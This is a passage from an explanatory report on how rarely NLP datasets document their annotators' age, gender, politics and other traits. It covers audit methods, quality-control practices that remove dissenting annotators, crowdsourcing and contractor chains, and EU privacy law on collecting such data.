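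For each task, the researchers wanted to fill in 26 fields, including how the developer recruited the annotators, whether they were paid and whether the paper gave their age. Reading every paper by hand would have been too expensive, so they first built a small set of reference answers. At least two of 12 academics read each paper and filled in the fields independently. They then discussed disagreements, and a third person settled any that remained. The reference set covered 72 tasks in 41 papers and cost an estimated €6,300 in staff time.

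They then gave six language models the same fields, with written rules for each, and compared the models' answers with the reference answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, matching 79.9% of the reference answers with an alpha of 0.61. Two human readers working independently had agreed with each other 79.2% of the time, with an alpha of 0.59.

That comparison slightly favours the model, because discussion had removed some human errors from the reference answers. When Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared the model with individual readers instead, agreement fell to 74.8%, while alpha hardly changed (0.60). So on average the model was about as reliable as one trained reader. The researchers used it to fill in the fields for all 2,667 tasks.

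The table shows how often papers reported each attribute, and how well the model agreed with the reference answers.

| Attribute | Reported, 2018–2021 (766 tasks) | Reported, 2022–2025 (1,901 tasks) | Model's agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% | 0.86 |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% | 0.87 |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% | 0.65 |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% | 0.53 |
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% | 0.60 |
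| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% | no cases to test |

The early percentages are based on very few tasks. Papers reported the annotators' ages for six tasks in 2018–2021 and their politics for one. In 2022–2025, they reported ages for 138 tasks and politics for 14.

With counts this low, a few mistakes by the model could matter. Its answer about age differed from the reference answer for two of the 64 tasks compared, or about 3%, which is several times the 0.8% reported for the early period. However, at most 0.8% of early tasks can be false positives, where the model found an age that the paper did not give, because the 0.8% includes every such task. False positives therefore cannot explain a rise to 7.3% unless the model made them far more often on recent papers. The model may also have missed some ages that papers did give, in which case the true rates are higher.

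The choice of papers probably raises the rates, because authors who mention annotators in an abstract may also describe them more fully. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that their rates may be too high for the field as a whole. Tasks about subjective language and social meaning, such as labelling hate speech or humour, also grew from 16% to 22% of the total. Papers on these topics report demographics somewhat more often, so the shift may explain a little of the increase.

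### How the coding rules affect the counts

The rise in the reporting of education, from 22.2% to 47.0%, is the most misleading figure in the table. The model was instructed to answer "yes" for education whenever a paper described highly expert annotators, on the grounds that calling people experts implies that someone checked their qualifications. A paper that said "two medical professionals labelled the notes" would therefore count as reporting education, even if it gave no degree or field of study.

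In the published counts, the model found highly expert annotators in 147 early tasks and 708 later ones. If it always followed the rule, it answered "yes" for all of these. That leaves only 23 of the 170 early "yes" answers (3.0% of early tasks) and 186 of the 894 later ones (9.8% of later tasks) that did not depend on the rule.

Some of the papers that used experts must also have stated the experts' education, so the true rates lie between these figures and the published ones. But nearly three-quarters of the apparent increase could be due to the growing use of experts.

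Residence also had a lenient rule. An indirect hint was enough, whereas age and gender required actual values, such as an average or a count. In a worked example the researchers gave the model, a developer restricted a Mechanical Turk task to workers in certain places, and the correct answer for residence was "yes". This lenient rule may be why papers seem to report residence more often than age or gender.

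A similar problem affects expertise, which papers appear to report for 86.5% of tasks. That figure includes the 40% of all tasks that the model classified as needing only general knowledge of language. Papers described an actual level of expertise for only 47% of tasks.

The scheme has no field for ethnicity or race, so this audit cannot show how often NLP papers report either one, although many of the experiments on group differences compared them. Ethnicity appears in the instructions only as a clue to language. If a paper gives the annotators' ethnicity and it matches the language of the task, the coder should record them as native speakers.

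Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite a paper by Janosch Haber and colleagues (2023) as one example of thorough reporting. Haber and colleagues hired 14 annotators to label online attacks in social media data from Singapore. They reported the annotators' ages, genders, languages and nationalities, and let them describe their ethnicity in their own words. The answers included Malay, Chinese, Gorontalo, Minang and Javanese. The coding scheme has no separate category for any of these details.

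The same paper reports that 11 of its 14 annotators were Indonesian, two were Malaysian and one preferred not to say, and that all of them lived mainly in their own countries. A reader can therefore work out that at least 13 of the 14 people who labelled the Singaporean data were neither from Singapore nor mainly living there. This may be less of a problem because the annotation was prescriptive, but readers could not have raised the question without this information.

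### Did the 2022 checklist help?

In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main NLP conferences, introduced a Responsible NLP Checklist for authors, which includes questions about their data and annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether reporting improved afterwards.

They first gave each task a score:

score = items reported ÷ items that apply to the task

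If 16 items apply to a task and the paper reports eight, the score is 0.5. Some items apply only in certain cases. An agreement statistic, for example, makes no sense for a task with a single annotator.

They then fitted an interrupted time series, a regression that allows a trend to change at a known date. With years counted from 2022, it can be written as

score = a + b × year + c × after + d × (year × after)

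where "after" is 0 before 2022 and 1 from 2022 onwards. The trend before the checklist is b. A sudden jump when it arrived would appear in c, and a change in the speed of improvement would appear in d.

Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, shifted modestly upward in 2022, and then rose more slowly than before. Kunilovskaya and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence the checklist brought a substantial immediate improvement.

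They also found that a change in the mix of tasks cannot fully explain the slowdown. Tasks in which people evaluate a model's output became much more common after 2022, and papers document these less fully than tasks that create a dataset, so their growing share would lower the average score. But scores levelled off at about the same time for both kinds of task.

The test is still weak. It covers only four years on each side of the change and has no comparison group of similar conferences without the checklist. The conferences also adopted the checklist at different times. The checklist was based on one that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, introduced in 2021, so some authors may have improved their reporting before the ACL asked them to. If they did, part of the effect would appear in the trend before the change.

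Differences between ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, the three conferences with the most papers in the sample, shrank after 2022. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that the checklist may have caused this, but ACL and NAACL had started from lower scores and were already catching up with EMNLP before then.

The test is even less informative about demographics. Age, gender, country of origin, country of residence and political orientation count towards the score only for tasks about subjective language and social meaning, which make up about a fifth of all tasks. Across all tasks, papers reported an average of 0.14 of these five items in the first period and 0.34 in the second. If the rise was similar for subjective tasks, and about 20 items apply to each, it added only 0.01 to their scores and about 0.002 to the overall average. The checklist could therefore have doubled demographic reporting with almost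 no change in the average score.

Papers reported annotators' age and gender more often after the checklist was introduced, but comparing two four-year averages cannot separate the checklist's effect from a trend that was already under way.

### Why another audit found demographics in 71% of papers

Mei and colleagues read 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long texts written by a model, such as summaries, stories or dialogue. They looked for any information at all about the evaluators' demographics and found none in 29% of the papers.

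Their form listed education, age, gender, language and country of residence, plus "other". A paper that said only that its annotators were native English speakers would therefore count as reporting demographics.

Mei and colleagues asked separately whether the annotators were students, authors or experts. They do not state whether a description such as "three PhD students" also counted as demographic information, but it probably did in many cases, because it gives a level of education. They offer a model paragraph, based on their own audit, as a minimum standard for authors. It describes five annotators as two PhD students, two master's students and an undergraduate, all experienced in reading and writing NLP papers. This would presumably count as demographic information under their rule, though it gives no one's age, gender or nationality.

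The two 2026 audits are much closer on individual items. Mei and colleagues found education in 48% of papers, language in 27% and gender in 12%. For 2022–2025, Kunilovskaya and colleagues found education for 47% of tasks, language proficiency for 26% and gender for 8%. It is not entirely clear from Mei and colleagues' wording whether their percentages refer to all the papers or only to the 71% with some information. If they refer only to the 71%, the share of all papers would be about 8.5% for gender, which is closer to the other audit's figure, but 34% for education, which is further from it.

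A rough calculation shows that the coding rule alone could produce a figure like 71%. Suppose that someone applied a rule like Mei and colleagues' to the tasks from 2022–2025, counting education, language, residence, gender and age. If papers reported each item independently of the others, the share of tasks with none of them would be

0.530 × 0.738 × 0.853 × 0.917 × 0.927 = 0.28

and 72% of tasks would have at least one. The close match is partly luck. In practice, papers that give gender often give age as well, which would lower the figure, while anything that counted as "other" would raise it.

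Under a stricter rule that counts only age, gender, country of origin and political orientation, papers reported at least one of these items for between 8% and 19% of the same tasks. The exact figure depends on how often papers reported the items together. The remaining 81% to 92% of tasks would count as having nothing reported, compared with 28% under the broad rule.

The difference in samples is unlikely to explain the gap. Mei and colleagues looked only at evaluations of model output, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers document this kind of task less fully than others. If the sample had any effect, it should have lowered Mei and colleagues' figure.

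Demographics were also hard to code consistently. Mei and colleagues' readers agreed only 53% of the time on the two questions that allowed several answers, one of which was about demographics, although this test used just five papers. A language model matched the human answers on demographics 58% of the time. This was below the 75% threshold the researchers had set, so they did not use the model to code demographics in the rest of their 1,891 papers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues did better with a newer model and a separate yes-or-no question for each attribute.

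| Audit | Sample with human annotators | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues (2020) | 74 papers, most of them classifying tweets | Any statement of who did the labelling; demographics not coded | 24% gave no information |
| Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) | 63 computer vision datasets, 1994–2020 | Annotator demographics anywhere in the documentation | 8% reported them |
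| Giner-Miguelez and colleagues (2024) | About 1,700 scientific data papers, 2015–2023 | Any profile of the annotating team | Among the items needing much better documentation |
| Kunilovskaya and colleagues (2026) | 1,901 NLP tasks, 2022–2025 | Six attributes counted separately; no ethnicity | Age 7.3%, gender 8.3%, politics 0.7% |
| Mei and colleagues (2026) | 284 NLP papers, 2024–2025 | Any demographic information, including education and language | 71% reported some |

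The strict counts are more useful to a reader who wants to know whether positionality could have affected the labels. Education can affect some labels, but a reader learns little from "three PhD students" about how the annotators might react to a comment about immigrants.

### Not reported and not collected

A "no" in an audit means that the researchers found nothing in the documents they read. The developer may never have asked the annotators about themselves, or may have asked and kept the answers private. The crowdsourcing platform may hold the information even if the developer never requested it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues explicitly instruct the model that "no" means only that the paper does not report an attribute.

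Some authors may also have recorded the information and then cut it. Geiger and colleagues point out that conferences and journals limit paper length, and that reviewers may ask for other material instead. Findings also depend on where auditors look. Scheuerman and colleagues searched websites and the datasets themselves, while Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave their model only the text of each paper. If a developer had put annotators' ages in a file released with the data, Scheuerman's team could have found them, but Kunilovskaya's would have recorded a "no". Mei and colleagues read only about the first human evaluation in each paper, so they would have missed a fuller description of a later one.

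A developer who collected information about the annotators but did not report it can still publish a summary for the dataset's users, if the annotators agreed to that. A developer who never asked would have to find the annotators again, which may be impossible years later if they were anonymous crowdworkers. All five teams studied documents rather than surveying developers, so their figures cannot show how many datasets fall into each group.

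A "yes" can also be misleading, because under Kunilovskaya and colleagues' rules a developer could get credit for reporting residence by restricting a task to certain countries, and for reporting education by calling the annotators experts, without asking anyone a question. Haber and colleagues are unusually clear about how they got their information. They state that the annotators filled in a survey about themselves, and that one declined to give a nationality and one declined to give an ethnicity.

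## The belief that annotators are interchangeable

Developers who expect any competent person to give the same label have little reason to ask who their annotators are. *The Consensus Trap*, which reviews 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025, describes current practice as treating workers like interchangeable "data processing units". Developers seldom state this belief as a principle, but they build it into routine quality control, which discards information about annotators at almost every step.

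### How quality control removes the annotator

Requesters often choose annotators by their record of accuracy, speed and agreement with others. A person can qualify on the same record both to draw boxes around cars and to judge insults, so the requester has no reason to ask about religion or home town. If earlier clients marked answers wrong whenever they differed from the majority, people who often disagree with the majority will already be scarce among those who qualify.

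Requesters also use gold questions, items whose answers are fixed in advance, often by an expert. They set these as an entrance test or mix them in with the ordinary items, and drop annotators who miss too many. This works well when the answers are beyond dispute. But if a gold question asks whether a joke is offensive, annotators pass by agreeing with whoever wrote the answer key. The requester sees only a low score, not why an annotator answered differently.

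Some developers then remove outliers, the annotators whose labels differ too often from everyone else's. The earlier example of ten annotators shows the effect this can have. Suppose the same eight people from group A and two from group B label 100 comments, and all ten agree on 60. The other 40 are about group B. Both members of group B find all 40 offensive, but only two members of group A agree on each comment, and that pair changes from comment to comment, so the majority label for all 40 is "not offensive".

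Each member of group A matches the majority on 90 comments, and each member of group B matches it on 60. A developer who drops anyone who matches it on fewer than 75 removes only the two members of group B.

| | All ten annotators | After removing outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators from group B | 2 | 0 |
| "Offensive" votes on the 40 comments | 40% | 25% |
| Pairs of labels that agree, all 100 comments | 79% | 83% |

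The filter has removed the annotators the comments were about, and the dataset looks better because agreement has risen. Unless the developer describes the filter, users of the dataset won't know that those annotators took part.

Majority voting hides even this change, because 40% and 25% both become "not offensive". The developer may publish a table of the annotators' ages and ethnicities, but nobody can connect it to the labels once the individual answers are gone. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, cite evidence that aggregated labels agree disproportionately with White annotators. *The Consensus Trap* describes a system by Gordon and colleagues that predicts how a jury of annotators with a chosen make-up would vote. Changing the jury's make-up altered 14% of the system's toxicity decisions.

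Finally, developers use annotator agreement to measure the quality of the annotations, which encourages them to design tasks that produce agreement. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers about their annotation projects. One had coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Her team could code each sentence or treat a whole exchange as one unit, and it chose the larger unit because it expected annotators to agree more. She recognised that the data now counted a claim about a woman once even if a listener heard it five times, although the repetition would affect the listener more.

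### What developers think about annotators

For *A hunt for the Snark*, Kapania, Taylor and Wang (2023) interviewed 16 people who work on AI and machine learning and surveyed 44. These practitioners had nuanced ideas about annotator diversity but rarely designed datasets with it in mind. In a summary with the same title, Wang (2023) reports that most survey respondents thought diversity influenced a dataset's quality, but few considered it when recruiting. Practitioners often chose annotators by language or location, and seldom by experience.

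Many practitioners said that annotator diversity was less relevant because their tasks were objective. They broke the work into simple, repeatable pieces and treated objectivity as a skill that annotators could learn. When annotators disagreed, practitioners blamed the guidelines, the task or the annotators' knowledge and motivation. A few recruited people from varied backgrounds, but they hoped that a mixture of perspectives would make the model neutral.

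The practitioners also described practical barriers. Many knew little about their annotators, because outside platforms hired them, and legal and privacy concerns limited what practitioners could ask. Because annotators were far away and deadlines were short, practitioners often resolved inconsistent labels themselves. Their schedules favoured larger datasets and better models, and teams in new application areas wanted a working product before they thought about diversity. Those who wanted a more varied pool struggled to decide which social categories mattered and to justify the expense.

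Kapania and colleagues argue that the barriers and the resistance reveal a belief that data can represent the world neutrally. But the barriers alone might explain much of the behaviour. A manager who cannot find out who the annotators are has a motive to say that it doesn't matter. Interviews cannot easily separate the two explanations, and the samples are too small to show how common these views are.

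Scheuerman and colleagues found a similar outlook in the documentation of computer vision datasets. They examined how developers praised their data and identified four values that the developers favoured over others.

| Favoured | Neglected | Example from the documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Care | One dataset's developers advertised a total cost of less than $250 |
| Universality | Contextuality (attention to place, time and use) | Developers called an age estimator "universal" because it had learned from varied internet photographs |
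| Impartiality | Positionality | The developers of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, listed disagreement between annotators as a problem for quality control |
| Work on models | Work on data | 85% of the papers that introduced a dataset also presented a new method or algorithm |

Developers often wrote about bias, usually meaning a skewed selection of images or an observer's mistakes. One of the organisers of PASCAL VOC, an image-recognition competition, checked each annotation. Scheuerman and colleagues argue that such checks ensure that annotators see the world as the developer does, and that developers then present the result as objective. On this view, developers treat an annotator's background as a source of error to control, which would help explain why the documentation gave annotators' demographics for only five of 63 datasets.

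They contrast this with the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of photographs of politicians. Its developers reported that a board-certified surgical dermatologist had supplied the reference labels, which gave readers a reason to trust the data. Inferring authors' values from what they leave out is risky, though, and Scheuerman and colleagues acknowledge that computer vision researchers might describe their own values differently.

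Researchers have criticised these habits for years, but developers still follow them. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which concerns arguments with an unstated premise, describes eliminating disagreement as standard practice. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement statistics, still warns readers against treating low agreement as evidence of poor data.

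Interviews by Harvey and colleagues suggest that some developers treat annotators as interchangeable without believing that they are. Seven of the ten interviewees calculated agreement between annotators, and most of those who managed projects tried to make it high. Four said that high agreement does not necessarily mean the labels are correct, but interviewees felt they needed it for other people to accept their data. One described a gap between what peer reviewers consider good enough and what researchers ought to do. Three thought that some of their items were ambiguous, but needed a single label for each because of how they planned to use the data.

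This belief can also cost annotators their pay. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. Disagreement on that scale was more likely due to unclear instructions or to items that could not be answered from the information given.

### The case for interchangeable annotators

In some tasks, developers are right to want interchangeable annotators. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a social media company that needs a model to apply its content policy. If each annotator followed their own idea of hate speech, the model would learn a mixture of policies that nobody had chosen. The company should therefore use prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply a written rule. The people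 who wrote the rule have already decided what counts as hateful, so ideally it makes no difference who applies it.

A written rule also helps people who object to the policy, because they can read and challenge it. A majority vote among anonymous annotators produces a policy of sorts too, but an unwritten one. With written guidelines, agreement between annotators is also a useful, if noisy, measure of quality, because disagreement means that either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need work. Röttger and colleagues think that in descriptive annotation, which asks for people's own views, agreement can at best measure how subjective the task is.

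They tested the effect of instructions by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered the same question as the second group but received only a short definition. The table includes Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement much as Krippendorff's alpha does.

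| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The kappa of 0.20 for the first group implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 67%.

Annotators given detailed guidelines disagreed about a quarter as often as those who gave their own views. The control group, given only a short definition, showed no such drop, and the posts that divided it did not differ systematically from those that divided the annotators giving their own views. Telling people to apply criteria apparently has little effect unless the criteria are detailed. According to Röttger and colleagues, most NLP datasets have left annotators' subjectivity unaddressed, so their labels are neither a consistent application of one policy nor an interpretable survey of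 people's opinions.

The case for treating annotators as interchangeable is also strong when anyone can check the answer, as in reading comprehension. On many other tasks, the average gaps between groups are small, so ignoring who the annotators are will often do little harm.

### Where rules leave room for judgement

Röttger and colleagues report agreement for each group of 20 as a whole, so their results do not show whether the remaining disagreements were related to annotators' social backgrounds.

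They expect some subjectivity to persist. No set of guidelines covers every post, and even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Explicit guidance may not remove bias either. They cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which targeted prompts reduced racial bias in hate speech labels without eliminating it. They therefore recommend a diverse group of annotators even for prescriptive tasks.

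*ToxiREX* (2026) shows how much room for judgement a shared scheme can leave. Annotators used the scheme to analyse toxic comments, and they all chose exactly the same answers for between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the question. When they reviewed their differences, they often decided that several answers were equally correct. Counting those cases as agreement and correcting errors raised the figure to at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, meaning that annotators had understood a comment differently but recognised the other interpretation as valid.

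Annotators' labels also depend on whether they are asked if someone broke a rule or only about the relevant facts. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which some people judged whether an outfit matched a description, while others judged whether it violated a dress code based on the same description. People were less likely to find a violation than to say that the outfit matched the description. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that annotators consider the possible consequences of their answers, such as a penalty for the wearer. A developer who trained a model on the factual labels to enforce the dress code would therefore get a stricter model than one who used the violation labels.

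Even tasks that look factual can depend on the annotator. Some people count a picture of a bird as a bird and others don't. Venezuelan workers appeared to mislabel images because the Spanish translations of some English category names covered slightly different sets of objects. A developer who had recorded the annotators' language could have found the cause. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, and noise alone could not explain it.

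Prescriptive annotation also gives great influence to the people who write the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing one belief to encode can mean disregarding minority views, especially if marginalised people have no part in the decision. Readers may learn more about such a dataset from who wrote its guidelines than from who labelled it.

### Statistical bias and social bias

Some practitioners whom Kapania and colleagues studied could not distinguish minority opinions from noise. Fleisig and colleagues trace this confusion partly to two meanings of "bias". In statistics, it is the difference between the expected value of an estimate and the true value:

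bias = expected label − true label

In its social sense, bias means prejudice against a person or group. If a developer treats the annotators' average as the truth, an annotator whose labels are usually far from it is statistically biased by definition, but she need not be prejudiced. She may belong to the community that a comment describes and recognise an insult that the others missed, in which case the average may be the socially biased label.

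Who counts as an outlier also depends on who else the developer hired. In the original example, if "offensive" counts as 1 and "not offensive" as 0, the average vote of eight people from group A and two from group B is 0.40. An "offensive" vote is therefore further from the average (0.60) than a "not offensive" vote (0.40). With five people from each group, the expected average rises to 0.625, and an "offensive" vote is now closer to it (0.375) than a "not offensive" vote (0.625).

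An annotator whose labels are far from the average may know more than the others, be prejudiced or be clicking at random. The distance could be the same in all three cases, so the developer needs other evidence to tell them apart.

Fleisig and colleagues think some annotators' opinions should sometimes count more than others. Majority voting gives each annotator the same weight, which may suit a community setting its own norms but would be unreasonable for a task that requires medical knowledge. They want developers to decide openly how far each task should rely on experts, and to accept lived experience as a form of expertise.

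Developers can also remove careless annotators without removing dissenters by checking everyone's answers on clear-cut items. In the example with 100 comments, a random clicker would match the majority about 50 times, not far below the 60 matches of each member of group B. But on the 60 comments where the groups agreed, the random clicker would match only about 30 times, and each member of group B would match all 60 times. Fleisig and colleagues cite a dataset by de Marneffe and colleagues that used clear-cut control items for this purpose.

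The pattern of disagreement can also help. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators labelled the sentiment of political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. In every batch, they confused "negative" and "neutral" more than any other labels, which the researchers attribute to indirect criticism that reads partly as a statement of fact. In later batches, confusion increased between all the labels, which the researchers attribute to people labelling mechanically and to poor scheduling. A developer can correct those problems without suppressing the disagreement over indirect criticism.

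Another method is to show annotators the same item twice, some time apart. An annotator with a settled view will usually give the same label again, however unpopular it is, while one choosing at random between two labels will repeat the first only half the time. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 count by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that only 56 of more than 80,000 NLP papers reported such a check.

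## Hiring chains, privacy law and incentives

Some developers want to know who their annotators are but can't find out. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, interviewed 30 people who had each built at least one dataset with fairness in mind. They probably cared more about annotators' backgrounds than most developers do, but they described contractors that withheld workers' identities, laws they did not fully understand and little credit from their research field for the effort.

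### What a crowdsourcing platform passes on

On a platform such as Mechanical Turk, the requester posts a task, sets a price and filters which workers can do it. The requester then downloads the answers, each with a code for the worker but no name, age or nationality. The platform holds more information about the workers because it has to pay them. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, quote earlier researchers who accused such platforms of hiding where the work happens and the workers' ethnicity, race and nationality.

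A requester that filters workers by a single trait learns only that trait. If it admits only workers in India, it knows where they live and nothing else about them. Díaz and colleagues point out that platforms differ in how much control they give requesters over who is in their pool. Prolific, which caters to academic researchers, is among the platforms that allow the most control. It asks people about themselves when they join, and researchers can select participants by their answers, as Pei and Jurgens did.

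Filtering annotators by country can also change the pool in ways the requester did not intend. Díaz and colleagues cite research showing that women make up over 60% of crowdworkers in the United States, while most crowdworkers elsewhere are men. A requester who moved a task from American to Indian workers might therefore reverse the gender balance without noticing. Crowdworkers in poorer countries also tend to be educated young men from the upper levels of local society, so Indian annotators may not represent the views of Indians in general.

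Platforms do not provide details about annotators by default, but on most of them a requester can add a short survey to the task. A few questions are usually enough to get the missing information.

### What a contractor keeps to itself

Large clients increasingly send labelling to annotation firms, which employ full-time staff and take on work in bulk. Wang and colleagues interviewed 25 annotators in India, 10 managers of such firms in several countries and 12 engineers who used the labels. The firms offered clients project managers, quality control and confidentiality agreements, which platforms generally did not.

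An employer with a payroll knows who its workers are, but intermediaries may separate it from the client. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes a company whose headquarters won labelling contracts and outsourced the work to separate annotation centres. The client's instructions pass through the headquarters and a centre before reaching an annotator, and the labels return the same way. Neither the centre nor the headquarters needs to pass on information about the annotators unless a contract requires it.

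According to Zhao and colleagues, contractors may refuse to disclose workers' demographics or even their location. One interviewee thought the pay was fair across countries but could not get exact figures because they were confidential. Another could not collect feedback directly from workers because of the design of the contractor's platform.

Confidentiality terms bind annotators too. Díaz and colleagues report that people who moderate disturbing content often have to sign agreements that stop them from discussing it with anyone, even to get support. A researcher who wanted to trace the annotators of a commercial dataset and ask about their backgrounds would face the same agreements.

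A client can negotiate most of this before it signs the contract. For instance, the contractor could run an anonymous survey of its staff and hand over the totals. A company that buys millions of labels can probably insist on that, but a university laboratory with a small budget probably can't. The contractor's existing files would contain only some of the information, because an employer usually knows its workers' ages and qualifications but is unlikely to know their politics or their beliefs about race. Nobody else in the chain will know these either unless somebody asks the workers.

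### What European privacy law prohibits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers information about any person who could reasonably be identified. It still covers a record that has a number in place of a name if the developer can link the number to the name. Organisations based in the EU must follow the GDPR wherever their annotators live.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These are:

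- health
- sex life and sexual orientation
- race and ethnicity
- religion and philosophical convictions
- politics
- membership of a trade union
- genetic data, and biometric data that someone uses to identify a person

Age, gender, nationality and education are not on the list. A developer still needs a lawful reason to record them, but doesn't need one of the special exceptions.

Some of the most informative attributes are also among the most protected. In the study by Sap and colleagues, annotators' politics predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts much better than their gender did. A developer may record gender under the ordinary rules but needs an exception to record politics. A questionnaire about racial attitudes would probably need one too, because the answers would reveal political opinions.

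The obvious exception is explicit consent. Annotators must expressly agree to a stated use of their information, and must be free to refuse or to withdraw later. This freedom is doubtful when the person asking also controls the annotator's income. The preamble to the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, warns that platform workers' consent "cannot be assumed to be freely given" and that platforms should therefore not rely on it. A preamble guides courts and does not itself impose duties, but a platform that relied on consent would be taking a considerable risk. A researcher is better placed to rely on consent when running an optional survey that has no effect on pay or future work.

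Another exception covers scientific research and statistics, if EU or national law allows it and requires suitable safeguards. A German law in some cases lets researchers use sensitive data without consent if the interest in the research clearly outweighs the person's interest in privacy. A company that labels data for an ordinary product would find it harder to qualify.

Even with a valid exception, developers must follow data minimisation, the rule that they may collect only what they need for a stated purpose. A developer could defend asking annotators about their religion if they were labelling comments about headscarves, but would struggle to if they were drawing outlines around cars. Developers often need only an annotator's age band, not their date of birth. The rule forbids collecting details just in case they prove useful, but it is compatible with Wylie's advice to work out which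 features of a person's position matter to each inquiry.

According to *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024) by Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, the directive also bars platforms' automated management systems from inferring certain information from personal data, including ethnicity, migration status, political opinions, religion, disability and sexual orientation. Most of the directive's rules on these systems apply whatever kind of contract the worker has.

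### The amendments of 2025 and 2026

Two EU reforms with similar names are relevant to annotators' data, but only one is law. The enacted one, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published on EUR-Lex in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* and amended the EU's AI Act. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, to process sensitive data to find and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to providers of other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use AI systems.

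The new provision, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, allows the processing only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must control who sees the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends.

A company could plausibly use Article 4a to check whether annotators from different ethnic groups had labelled its training data differently, since synthetic data would not show how real annotators had labelled. But the company could not then publish each annotator's ethnicity alongside the labels, which would help the dataset's later users. Nor could a contractor that had collected the information under the article pass it to a client. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the article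 doesn't require anyone to carry out such a check.

The other reform, called simply the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR itself. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) that negotiations could begin only after the European Parliament settled its own position. The reform had therefore not yet changed Article 9.

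The proposed EU exception for sensitive data in AI development would do little for annotator surveys even if it passed. According to a paper from the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, the exception would apply only when an organisation does not aim to process such data but some remains anyway. It would therefore not cover a developer who asks annotators about their religion, because that developer aims to process the data.

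The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not always count as personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. That might have made it easier to share annotator records that use codes instead of names. The governments rejected the change.

### Questions an employer may not ask

One of the people Zhao and colleagues interviewed valued annotators with varied backgrounds and beliefs, but found them hard to recruit because some facts about their lives "might even be illegal to ask about". Whether a question is legal depends on the country, what the employer asks and when, and few researchers have a lawyer to consult.

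In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers to ask applicants about disabilities before making a job offer. Britain's Equality Act 2010 restricts questions about health at the same stage, but makes an exception for monitoring diversity. EU directives from 2000 prohibit discrimination in hiring by ethnic origin, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation. They do not forbid every question about these things, but if an employer asks an applicant her religion and then rejects her, she can use the question as evidence in a discrimination claim.

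An employer can avoid much of this trouble by asking after hiring, on a voluntary form that managers do not see. Many of these rules protect only employees and job applicants but, as Díaz and colleagues note, crowdworkers in the United States count as independent contractors.

Choosing annotators by ethnicity is legally riskier than asking them their ethnicity. The EU directives allow an employer to require a characteristic if the job genuinely depends on it. A developer could argue that judging attacks on a group requires annotators from that group, and the studies that found the largest gaps on such posts would support this. The same argument would be weak for rating the politeness of emails, where the gaps are modest.

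### Why annotators may refuse or give false answers

Annotators also have reasons to withhold personal information. A gay annotator in a country that criminalises homosexuality takes a serious risk by coming out to a foreign company, whatever the company promises. Others may fear losing work if they answer honestly. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers said they had had work rejected or had not been paid, and reports that Amazon suspended the accounts of people who criticised it. Workers in that position can reasonably suspect that a requester will use personal information against them.

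Employees of annotation firms have more protection but not much more security. Wang and colleagues found that their contracts typically lasted 12 to 18 months, and that managers raised the daily target as soon as annotators could meet it. Annotators may therefore not feel free to decline a survey that their employer calls voluntary.

Annotators may also lie to get work. Some requesters block whole countries, which gives people there a reason to claim they live elsewhere. Screening questions also encourage lying when workers can guess which answer leads to a job, and false answers do the most damage when the requester is looking for a small group.

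Suppose 10,000 workers answer a screening question and 2% of them belong to the group the requester wants. If those 200 people answer truthfully and only 3% of the other 9,800 lie, 294 impostors will pass the screening and make up 60% of the pool. If half the workers belonged to the group, the same rate of lying would make impostors only 3% of the pool.

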